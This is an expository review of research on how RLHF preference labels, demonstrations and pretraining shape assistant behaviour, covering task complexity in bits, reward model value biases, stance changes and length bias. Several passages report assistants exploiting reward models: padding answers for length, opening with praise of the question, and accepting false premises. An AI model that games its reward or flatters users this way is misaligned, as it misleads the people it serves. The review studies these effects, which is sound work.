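But the examples depended indirectly on human feedback. Lin and colleagues had noticed that people preferred the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were polite, well organized and engaging. They rewrote their examples in a similar style, with an opening that acknowledges the question, a detailed list and a closing summary with any safety warnings. OpenAI had needed labelers to find out that people like such answers, but after that anyone could describe the style in a page of text.

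### Assistants in the pretraining data

Human feedback on one assistant may also affect later base models. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people have posted huge numbers of its answers online, and any pretraining dataset that includes recent web text probably contains many of them, including refusals. If a base model from 2025 declines to help build a bomb, it may have learned this from ordinary human writing or from the answers of an assistant that OpenAI's labelers helped to train.

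This problem affects some experiments more than others. The models that Askell and colleagues used came before ChatGPT, so their avoidance of harm is the best evidence that pretraining on human text can produce such behavior by itself. That evidence is limited, because the models had a prompt describing a polite assistant, and they avoided harm often but not reliably. LIMA and URIAL used base models released in 2023, whose training data probably contained few such transcripts. Results from models released in 2025 or later are much harder to interpret.

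To separate the two explanations, researchers could pretrain two models on the same web text, but with anything that looks like an assistant's answer removed from one copy, and compare how many demonstrations each model needs. Without such a test, we can't conclude that the assistants of 2022 needed as little further training as recent base models do.

### Measuring a task in bits

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis pointed out that "knowledge", "abilities" and "format" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measurable quantity. A task, in their definition, is a range of possible inputs, the probability of each input and a rule for scoring answers. The task's complexity at a target score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that averages at least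 δ:

C(task, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

A program that solves grade-school math problems with 90% accuracy presumably has to be very long, because it must understand English and plan the steps of a solution. But if the program can also use a pretrained model's weights, θ, which don't count toward its length, it may be very short, because the model already contains most of what the task requires. The length of the shortest such program is the conditional complexity, C(task, δ | θ). The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks that are otherwise complex become simple given a pretrained model.

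Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any program that reaches the target score gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones in three ways:

- Store some training examples in the program, and have it train the model on them before answering. The model helps to compress the examples, since text that it predicts well takes up few bits.
- Store a small set of already trained LoRA parameters instead of the training data.
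- Store a compressed prompt with instructions or examples, as in URIAL, and leave the model unchanged.

Prompts, stored examples and stored parameters correspond to three common arguments for the hypothesis, which are that a model needs only a prompt, a few examples or a few changed parameters. Measuring all three in bits makes them comparable. Most of the shortest programs used prompts and gave modest improvements. Stored examples worked best at medium lengths, and stored parameters worked best at the longest.

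The tests used three open base models from 2025: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo3. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems. IFEval tests whether a model follows rules that a computer can check, such as writing only in lowercase or using no commas. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human translation.

| Base model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
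| Olmo3-32B | Math (GSM8K) | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | Math (GSM8K) | About 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Math (GSM8K) | About 5 million bits | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3 | Math (GSM8K) | About 50 billion bits | 58.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French translation | 3,992 bits | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | Following rules (IFEval) | About 25 million bits | 68.5% |

Without any adaptation, none of the three models got more than 29.6% of the math problems right. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. If that program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, the Python script for using the prompt took up 3,704 bits and the prompt itself only about 650. Making the program almost 300 times as long raised the score by 6 more percentage points.

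Following rules took larger programs. The models needed a little over 10 million bits to reach their best scores on IFEval, except Olmo3-7B, which needed about 25 million.

These upper limits can be very loose. The 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 come from storing a new value for each of its 3 billion parameters, but the true complexity must be much lower. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the entire math training set at about 30 million bits, and a program that stored this data and repeated the training should produce nearly the same parameters.

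They also ran the tests on the finished assistants that the developers had made from SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B. Scores rose, with SmolLM3's going from 58.4% to 82.8% on math and from 49.6% to 70.5% on following rules. Lengthening programs beyond 10,000 bits also no longer made much difference. Pretraining had made high scores possible, but reaching them could take millions of bits of further instruction. Later training had put those bits into the model, so users no longer needed to supply them.

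Olmo3's developers used about 45 billion tokens for that later training, roughly 80,000 times as many as there were in the answers from InstructGPT's demonstrations. It also included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the effect.

### What 10 million bits implies about InstructGPT

The 10 million bits for IFEval are more than 13 times the most that InstructGPT's rankings could have carried, even counting ties. Adding InstructGPT's demonstrations would still leave the total below 10 million bits. There are several problems with concluding from this that the rankings could not have taught GPT-3 to follow instructions.

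The figure of 10 million bits is an upper limit, since a shorter program may exist. Programs that store training examples also record irrelevant details, in this case the exact wording of answers by another Olmo3 model. A reward for obeying the rules would need far fewer bits, as the experiment with 13 trained parameters suggests. The figure is also for the best score these models reached, and the math results show that a much shorter program can achieve most of the improvement.

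InstructGPT's own training gives another upper limit. In principle, a program could turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT if it contained OpenAI's training code, prompts, demonstrations and rankings, along with the seeds for any random choices. It wouldn't need to store the answers that labelers ranked, since the models could regenerate them. The prompts for the ranked answers alone probably contain more than two million tokens, or 2 to 6 million bits, so the labelers' choices would take up a small part of a program that mostly describes situations.

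The comparison does show that if no program much shorter than 10 million bits could bring GPT-3 to a given standard of rule-following, the rankings couldn't have specified that behavior without the prompts and demonstrations. We don't know whether any of InstructGPT's behavior was that complex, because nobody has measured task complexity with GPT-3's weights.

### Whether a thousand examples are enough

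Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) objected in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more training examples, roughly following a power law. If later training taught only a format, performance should level off after a few examples. They also trained one model on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and others on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The specialized models were much more accurate on math and multi-step reasoning questions. Lambert makes a similar objection.

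One of their results also raises doubts about how researchers had tested the hypothesis. When GPT-4o compared answers to math problems, it preferred the LIMA-style model's answers to the specialized model's, even though the LIMA-style model got many of the problems wrong. The original case for LIMA relied mostly on judges choosing between answers, and they may reward an assistant's manner even when the content is worse. Zhou and colleagues did check 50 of LIMA's answers by hand and found that 88% met the requirements of the prompt, but that sample is too small to show how often its facts were wrong.

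Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis does not require performance to level off quickly. Some tasks may take a great deal of information to do perfectly but very little to do well, which is why their definition includes a target score. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on math with a program the size of one small image, and their largest programs barely improved on that. Both sides could be right, since the first 72 points took little information and the next few took much more.

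Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high the score, for a task to count as superficial, because they see no principled place to draw the line. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute. It is more useful as a way to ask how many bits a particular behavior requires than as a yes-or-no claim about all of an assistant's later training.

### Skills, format and rare situations

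Most of these tests measured whether a model could do something, such as solve a problem or leave out commas, or whether people liked its answers. Few measured what a model would do when helpfulness conflicted with something else. Askell and colleagues wrote about 50 test questions on harmlessness, and LIMA was tested on 30 sensitive prompts. WorldPM came closest to testing values when it measured subjective preferences, where 15 million votes helped only slightly more than 3 million did.

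Rare failures also have little effect on average scores. The definition of task complexity weights each input by its probability, so if a program behaves terribly on one request in 10,000, its score barely drops. Small tests are unlikely to contain such requests. If an assistant misbehaved on one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 300 prompts, the number in LIMA's evaluation, would have a 74% chance of including none of those prompts.

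A computer can score math and rule-following. Measuring the complexity of good conduct would require a rule that scores any answer to any possible request. Developers collected preference labels because they had no such rule.

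## Experiments that hold the labels fixed and change the model

Several teams have trained different reward models on the same labeled comparisons to test whether the labels alone determine what a model prefers. If the resulting preferences differ, something other than the labels must be responsible, such as pretraining, earlier assistant training or chance. If they agree, the labels may be the cause, but so may anything else the models have in common.

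### Why many reward models fit the same comparisons

A reward function gives every possible answer a score. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions can often fit the data equally well, even when the data is unlimited. For example, adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry formula's predictions.

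This ambiguity is harmless in RLHF because an assistant only chooses between answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to the reward of every answer multiplies each answer's weight by the same number, which cancels out when we rescale the probabilities to total one. Skalse and colleagues give a general test, under which ambiguity doesn't matter if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in its intended use.

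Other ambiguities do affect the assistant's behavior. If people always picked the better answer, their choices would reveal the order of the answers but not the distances between them. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 would fit those choices as well as scores of 1, 2 and 100, but training on the second set would push an assistant much harder toward the top answer. Human inconsistency helps because the Bradley-Terry model estimates the distance between two answers from how often people choose each one.

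A bigger problem with a limited number of comparisons is that they may not determine how a reward model scores answers unlike any the labelers saw. Suppose the preferred answer in every training pair was both more polite and more accurate. One reward model might learn to score politeness and another accuracy. Both would predict every label, including those in a test set from the same source, but they would disagree about a rude, correct answer.

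Which rule a model learns depends partly on its pretraining. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) represents all possible answers as points in a network. Each comparison links two points. The pretrained model adds links between answers it already represents as similar, so a judgment about one affects the score of the other. The reward model scores a new answer by reaching it through some combination of these links. The theory makes the simplifying assumption that training uses the network as well as possible, but it explains how two models could learn different rules from the same labels, since their pretraining gives them different links.

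### Changing only the random seed

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. The seed set the initial parameters and the sample of text each copy saw. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again varying only the seed, which gave 25 at each size. For one task, they trained the reward models on half of the 44,000 comparisons in Anthropic's first helpfulness batch.

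The 25 largest helpfulness reward models predicted new comparisons from the same source as their training data with almost equal accuracy, averaging 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 new answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time. The same was true of reward models for summaries and of models of every size.

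Disagreement would matter little if several of the 16 answers were about equally good, so Eisenstein and colleagues had the reward models score each other's picks. Reward models from other pretraining runs scored a model's picks significantly lower than those from its own run did, and the gap persisted in the largest models. On the summary task, reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

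Combining five reward models from different pretraining runs gave better results than using one, but faults that all five shared remained. For example, assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Either the labels or the pretraining text, which came from one source, could explain a shared fault like this. Disagreements among the models are easier to interpret because they show judgments that the labels did not determine.

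### Freedom and love

Reward models built on different companies' base models differ more systematically. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) introduced a way to see this by having a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

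Some of the same researchers then ran a larger study. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading public reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and ranked 263 words by score. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had developed, and were either agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "ability"), or communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "family").

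When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just a general tendency to rank certain words highly. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

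The ten highest-scoring tokens for the Llama-based models included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so these models didn't rank agency above communion outright. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

A second dictionary, covering five moral themes, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about loyalty and sanctity lower, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. This looks more like a difference in which words the models score highly in general than in their values.

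### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues found the same agency and communion pattern in language models that had not been trained as reward models. They looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to each word as an answer. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, both in the assistant versions and in the versions that had only been pretrained.

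They also expressed the difference between the two models as a reward function. In theory, RLHF multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β). Reversing this formula gives the reward that would turn one language model into another:

r = β × ln(q / p) + a constant for each prompt,

where p is the first model's probability for an answer and q is the second model's. The trouble with this measure is that it exaggerates tokens that neither model would ever use. If a token's probability rose from one in a trillion to one in a billion, ln(q / p) would be 6.9. For a word that rose from 10% to 60%, it would be only 1.8. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each token by its average probability in the two models:

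weighted score = ½ (p + q) × ln(q / p).

The word that rose from 10% to 60% now scores 0.63, and the obscure token scores almost nothing.

With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" got the highest score of any token, and "Love" got the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 assistants, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

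This suggests that the difference came from pretraining, although it doesn't show what in the pretraining caused it. Both base models date from 2024, so their pretraining text may already have included other assistants' answers.

### How many comparisons it took to narrow the gap

The ten public reward models differed in their training data and methods as well as their base models. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from the Llama and Gemma assistants with identical settings and data. They used either about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 from another public collection.

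In the Skywork run, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In the runs with other amounts of data, the gap was smaller when there were more comparisons, and overcoming it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Using a different collection of comparisons made little difference.

Training on 100,000 comparisons does not always close the gap between reward models built on different base models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favored communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based one after 106,000 comparisons. In the Skywork run, the gap between the Qwen-based model and the others didn't narrow at all. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000 comparisons.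 Its training method preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and may also have preserved the base model's leanings.

Anthropic's early assistants had about 162,000 comparisons and InstructGPT had 33,207 rankings, so both datasets were small enough that a base model's leanings could plausibly have survived. The controlled experiments can't show whether they did, because they used models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They also measured only two dimensions of value, and others might need more or less data.

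The question about the greatest thing ever is also unlike most of what labelers judge. If few training pairs resembled it, the reward models' scores had to depend on what the models had learned in earlier training, and the scores might agree much better on ordinary requests. The 2025 study found similar patterns in high-scoring answers of several tokens, but those are still far shorter than an assistant's usual answers.

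The controlled runs also started from models that Google, Meta and Alibaba had already trained as assistants, so some of the differences between the models may come from earlier preference labels. The versions of Llama and Gemma with only pretraining show a matching pattern, so earlier labels are unlikely to be the full explanation for those two. Christian and colleagues don't report that check for Qwen.

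### Reward models work best with their relatives

Base models also affect how reward models judge full-length answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 977 prompts from eight assistants and had many reward models rank them. Reward models gave slightly higher ranks to answers from their own base model's family than other reward models did. All of them ranked the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain this. The effect appeared with every preference dataset the researchers tried.

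The base model had a larger effect on what the reward models were good at. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from different base models on the same two preference datasets, then tested whether they could pick the one correct answer out of four. On math, the best reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6%, compared with 61.7% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 69.9% for a Llama model almost ten times as large. On safety, the smaller Llama model did better than Qwen, scoring 89.6% to Qwen's 79.8%.

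Their most practical result came from using the reward models to train an assistant. Each run started from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, which had been through supervised fine-tuning and averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Training with a reward model built from that same Tülu model raised the average to 60.4, while two reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised it only to 54.5 and 55.8. All three reward models had learned from the same preference data, and the two Llama-based ones had scored higher on the RewardBench 2 test.

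Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were built from the same pretrained model, so pretraining can't explain this difference. It must come from their later training, or from chance, since there were only a few runs. Meta's practice of building its reward models from its own chat models may therefore have mattered more than people realized at the time.

### How to describe a bad cake

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar effects in assistants themselves, using a test that psychologists had designed for people. In the test, someone who has baked a cake asks a speaker for an opinion, and the speaker privately thinks the cake deserves, say, one star out of five. The model picks what the speaker would say from eight options: four descriptions and their negations. "Not amazing" is a typical human compromise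 between honesty and kindness.

To interpret the choices, Murthy and colleagues fitted a formula from earlier research on politeness. It assumes that speakers tend to choose phrases with a high total value, where

total value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression.

The last term covers how the speaker comes across, for example as honest but tactful. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ show how much a speaker cares about each goal, and the researchers estimated them from each model's choices throughout training.

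Researchers trained two assistants, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's comparisons. They used either DPO or PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. Under every combination, Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did and less on the impression it made. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training, and the two models' weightings never converged.

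The results also depended on the preference data. Training on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, led to more weight on information, while training on Anthropic's human comparisons led to more weight on kindness. The effect on kindness was clearer with DPO than with PPO, which makes sense because all the PPO runs used the same existing reward model and only the DPO runs learned directly from each dataset's labels. Before DPO or PPO, the researchers had also trained the models to imitate each dataset's preferred answers, which could have caused part of the difference.

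Murthy and colleagues suggest that the base model may matter more than the preference data. In their experiment, training on the same data didn't make the models alike. However, they compared only two models and two datasets, and both models had already had extensive assistant training. Which factor seems to matter more depends on how different the chosen models and datasets were.

### Following one model through the stages

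These comparisons between models can't separate what an assistant learned in pretraining from what it learned in supervised fine-tuning. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by starting with base models and measuring their stances throughout later training. The study used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral, and its classifications matched the researchers' 92% of the time in a sample of 100.

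Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances quickly. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of model-written examples, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

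The models had learned the stances in their training examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. The researchers checked 500 neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals, which they trace to ChatGPT. OpenAI's labelers may therefore have influenced these stances indirectly, through demonstrations.

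Preference optimization on UltraFeedback usually changed the stances less. Support for action on climate change still rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, so Bhatia and colleagues go too far in calling the change minimal. Most other changes on the three topics they highlight were 0.13 or smaller.

One likely reason is that the preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback and in Anthropic's data usually take about the same stance and differ mostly in style, such as length and tone. If both answers to a question about immigration are neutral, training the model to prefer one of them should not make it less neutral.

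### The same pairs with opposite labels

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one set of assistants with the supporting answer always labeled as better, and another set with the labels reversed. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model previously trained on WildChat.

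| Topic | Method | Change in supportive answers when labels favored support | Change in opposed answers when labels favored opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | DPO | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | PPO | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Immigration | PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |

This is a nearly ideal test of whether labels determine a behavior, because only the labels changed. With DPO, the labels largely determined the assistant's stance on abortion, even though one bit is enough to record which of the two sets of labels the researchers used.

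With PPO, the same labels had almost no effect. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and found that weakening it allowed larger changes. The penalty may not be the only reason, because training with PPO on UltraFeedback had changed the climate answers by 0.20. The set of contrasting pairs was less than a sixth the size of UltraFeedback, so PPO had fewer chances to update the model.

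Ordinary preference data may leave an assistant's values unchanged only because the compared answers didn't differ in values, so such a result doesn't show that labels can't set them. This probably happened with InstructGPT on most moral questions, since few of its ranked prompts asked for a moral judgment, and the answers to those may have differed mainly in style. A few thousand well-chosen pairs of answers might have given it firm opinions, though perhaps not with PPO and the penalty that OpenAI used.

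In the experiment, every label on a topic favored the same side, so human labelers would also have had to agree with one another to have the same effect. If half of OpenAI's labelers had preferred answers supporting abortion rights and half answers opposing them, their labels would have mostly canceled out, and InstructGPT's stance would still have depended on its demonstrations and pretraining.

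## What human feedback visibly changed

OpenAI's smallest InstructGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters, and labelers preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The two models have the same design, so the difference came from the human data. For the requests OpenAI's customers were making, training on that data improved answers more than making the model a hundred times larger did. The data included written demonstrations as well as rankings, however, and the demonstrations alone might have been enough to produce this result.

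### What the rankings added to the demonstrations

Ouyang and colleagues compared the largest InstructGPT with several other versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

| Opponent | Training after pretraining | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt | None | 71% |
| SFT model | OpenAI's demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | About a million examples of academic language tasks | 78% |
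| GPT-3 trained on T0 | About a million examples of academic language tasks | 79% |

The prompt in the second row was a set of examples that put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a good one, and OpenAI kept the one the reward model scored highest. The prompt roughly doubled GPT-3's share of the votes, from 15% to 29%.

The SFT model is the best baseline for judging what the rankings added. InstructGPT beat it almost three times out of four, so reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores clearly improved the answers. The comparison is imperfect because the reinforcement learning also used about 31,000 more prompts. We also can't use these win rates to divide the improvement into shares, because InstructGPT beat the SFT model about as often as it beat GPT-3 with a prompt, even though the SFT model did better than prompted GPT-3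 when Ouyang and colleagues compared all the models with the same baseline.

The last two rows of the table show how much the choice of examples matters. FLAN and T0 are public collections of mostly tasks that a computer can score, such as classification. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas, and about 13,000 demonstrations of that were more useful to them than a million examples of other kinds of tasks.

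The same contractors supplied the training data and did most of the judging, so InstructGPT might have learned only their tastes. OpenAI checked this with a second group who had labeled none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

Labelers also recorded what was wrong with each answer. InstructGPT attempted the right task and obeyed explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, it invented content 21% of the time, versus 41% for GPT-3. Some of that improvement may just be better instruction-following, since a request for a summary implies adding nothing. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the 1.3-billion-parameter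 version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

The results on toxic language also seem to show that InstructGPT was more obedient than GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful answers, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic ones. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic answers, InstructGPT's were much more toxic than GPT-3's. OpenAI had told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training.

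### Questions about code and instructions in other languages

InstructGPT also followed kinds of instructions that its labelers had rarely seen. When given a short program and asked what one of its lists was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. InstructGPT explained the list in a paragraph, though not quite correctly. It could also follow instructions in other languages, as with the French story about the frog, but it often replied in English.

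OpenAI did not measure either ability. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate what they had noticed, and GPT-3 could do the same tasks with more careful prompting. GPT-3 answered the question about the list in about half of its attempts. So the ability to read code and French came from pretraining, and the habit of treating a prompt as a request carried over from the human data. The examples don't show whether the SFT model had already learned that habit from demonstrations.

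InstructGPT's habit of answering whatever people asked could also lead it to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said there were many theories and listed several. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few questions with false premises.

### Testing generalization directly

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tested whether a model trained with RLHF handles new situations better than one trained only by imitation (SFT). They compared the two versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMa model, using GPT-4 as the judge.

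RLHF gave better answers than SFT on every test, but the evidence that it *generalizes* better comes mostly from one test. Both summarization models learned from Reddit posts and then had to summarize news articles. The RLHF version was better on both, but the two got worse by about the same amount when they moved to news. The models trained to follow general instructions were first tested on a mixture of requests from other sources, and again they handled the change about equally well. RLHF held up much better than SFT only on the hardest test, which used instructions with several steps that often built on one another.

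The reward model, trained on about 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, generalized well to news summaries. It predicted people's choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6% of the time on news, even though people agreed with each other less about the news.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on how much worse a model trained with RLHF can do on new data than on its training data. For n training samples, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data cuts it in half. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the training data covers those features well enough. Real reward models are more complicated, but the second assumption may help explain the socks example, since thousands more ordinary questions would not have taught InstructGPT to reject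 a false premise.

### Fewer ways of answering

Kirk and colleagues also had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike than the SFT model's, both in wording and in meaning. The RLHF model's summaries were no less likely to contradict each other, so the model mainly lost variety in how it expressed things. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike.

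Labelers compared answers in pairs, so their labels could not have recorded a preference for sameness, which is a property of many answers together. The training method seems to be responsible for the loss of variety. When Kirk and colleagues used the reward model only to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, summaries of different posts stayed about as varied as before. Strengthening the KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its starting point, made its answers to a given prompt even less varied and also worse.

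This result covers only summaries. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between their instruction-following models, perhaps because their measures work best on short texts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a controlled study of the separate training steps, found that SFT and reward-based training change different kinds of diversity. Developers have tried to restore diversity, and *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one method that did so but reduced alignment.

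### Why the answers got longer

People who used early assistants often noticed their long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause by training 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with RLHF on three preference datasets, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. Only the WebGPT labels came from paid annotators. The Stack labels came from StackExchange votes, and the RLCD pairs came from a model that wrote one answer meant to be better and one meant to be worse.

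| Dataset | How often the longer answer won | Average length before and after RLHF | Share of the reward gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 to 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 to 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 to 94 tokens | 27% |

To get the last column, Singhal and colleagues compared the scores of answers of similar length before and after RLHF. With WebGPT, these scores hardly rose, so almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers.

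They then replaced the reward model with a one-line formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. A panel of OpenAI models preferred the resulting assistant to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for an assistant trained with the reward model learned from WebGPT's 19,600 human comparisons. Results were equally close on the other two datasets. By this measure, training on human comparisons improved the assistant little more than rewarding length alone.

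Any bias the panel had toward long answers can't be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues had the SFT model write eight answers and kept the longest, the answers were longer than those from the length-only training (141 tokens compared with 118), yet the panel preferred them to ordinary SFT answers only 48% of the time. They suspect that the KL penalty made the difference, because repetitive padding would have moved the model far from its starting point, so the model could write more with the smallest penalty by being more descriptive.

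The reward models relied on length because they learned few other patterns from the preference data. On most training pairs, they never became confident about which answer was better. When they were confident, they usually scored the longer answer higher, including in most of the cases where they were confident but wrong.

Removing the bias toward longer answers from the data had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs from the Stack data until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The new assistant's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF, and the panel preferred them to the standard RLHF model's answers 57% of the time. This is good evidence that the bias in the labels caused the long answers. When the WebGPT data was balanced the same way, the resulting reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

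### How a 55% lean becomes a habit

A simplified example shows how labels that favored longer answers only 55.7% of the time could more than double the average length of an assistant's answers.

Suppose labelers compare pairs of equally good answers, one of which opens by praising the question, and they choose the one with praise 55% of the time. A single label provides almost no information (about 0.007 bits), and a 55 to 45 split in a hundred labels could easily be luck. But in 10,000 labels, a 5,500 to 4,500 split is ten standard deviations from even, so a reward model can learn the preference reliably.

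Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 55% chance of winning corresponds to a difference in score of

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

That difference is small, and it is exactly right for predicting the labelers' choices. If training reaches the theoretical optimum, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of praise by e^(0.20/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05, which makes the multiplier about 55. If the SFT model praised the question in 10% of its answers, the odds would rise from 1:9 to about 6:1, and the finished assistant would praise it in 86% of its answers. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it would do so in more than 99.9%.

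In this example, the labelers had a slight preference and the reward model predicted it accurately. Training exaggerated that preference without anyone making a mistake, because it pushes the model toward the highest-scoring answers. A feature that people like slightly more often than not therefore ends up in nearly every answer. The effect of any one feature is weaker in practice, because training usually stops well short of the optimum and answers differ in many ways at once. The preference also has to be consistent, because opposite preferences cancel out.

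### What else the labels favored

Singhal and colleagues chose in advance to study length. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a method that finds features automatically. For each pair of answers, they converted both texts to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network, a sparse autoencoder, learned to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features, and a language model put each feature into words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when length stayed the same.

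The analysis covered seven datasets, excluding questions with a correct answer, such as math problems. A small number of features recovered about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over chance. A large part of what a model learns from these labels can therefore be described with a few features.

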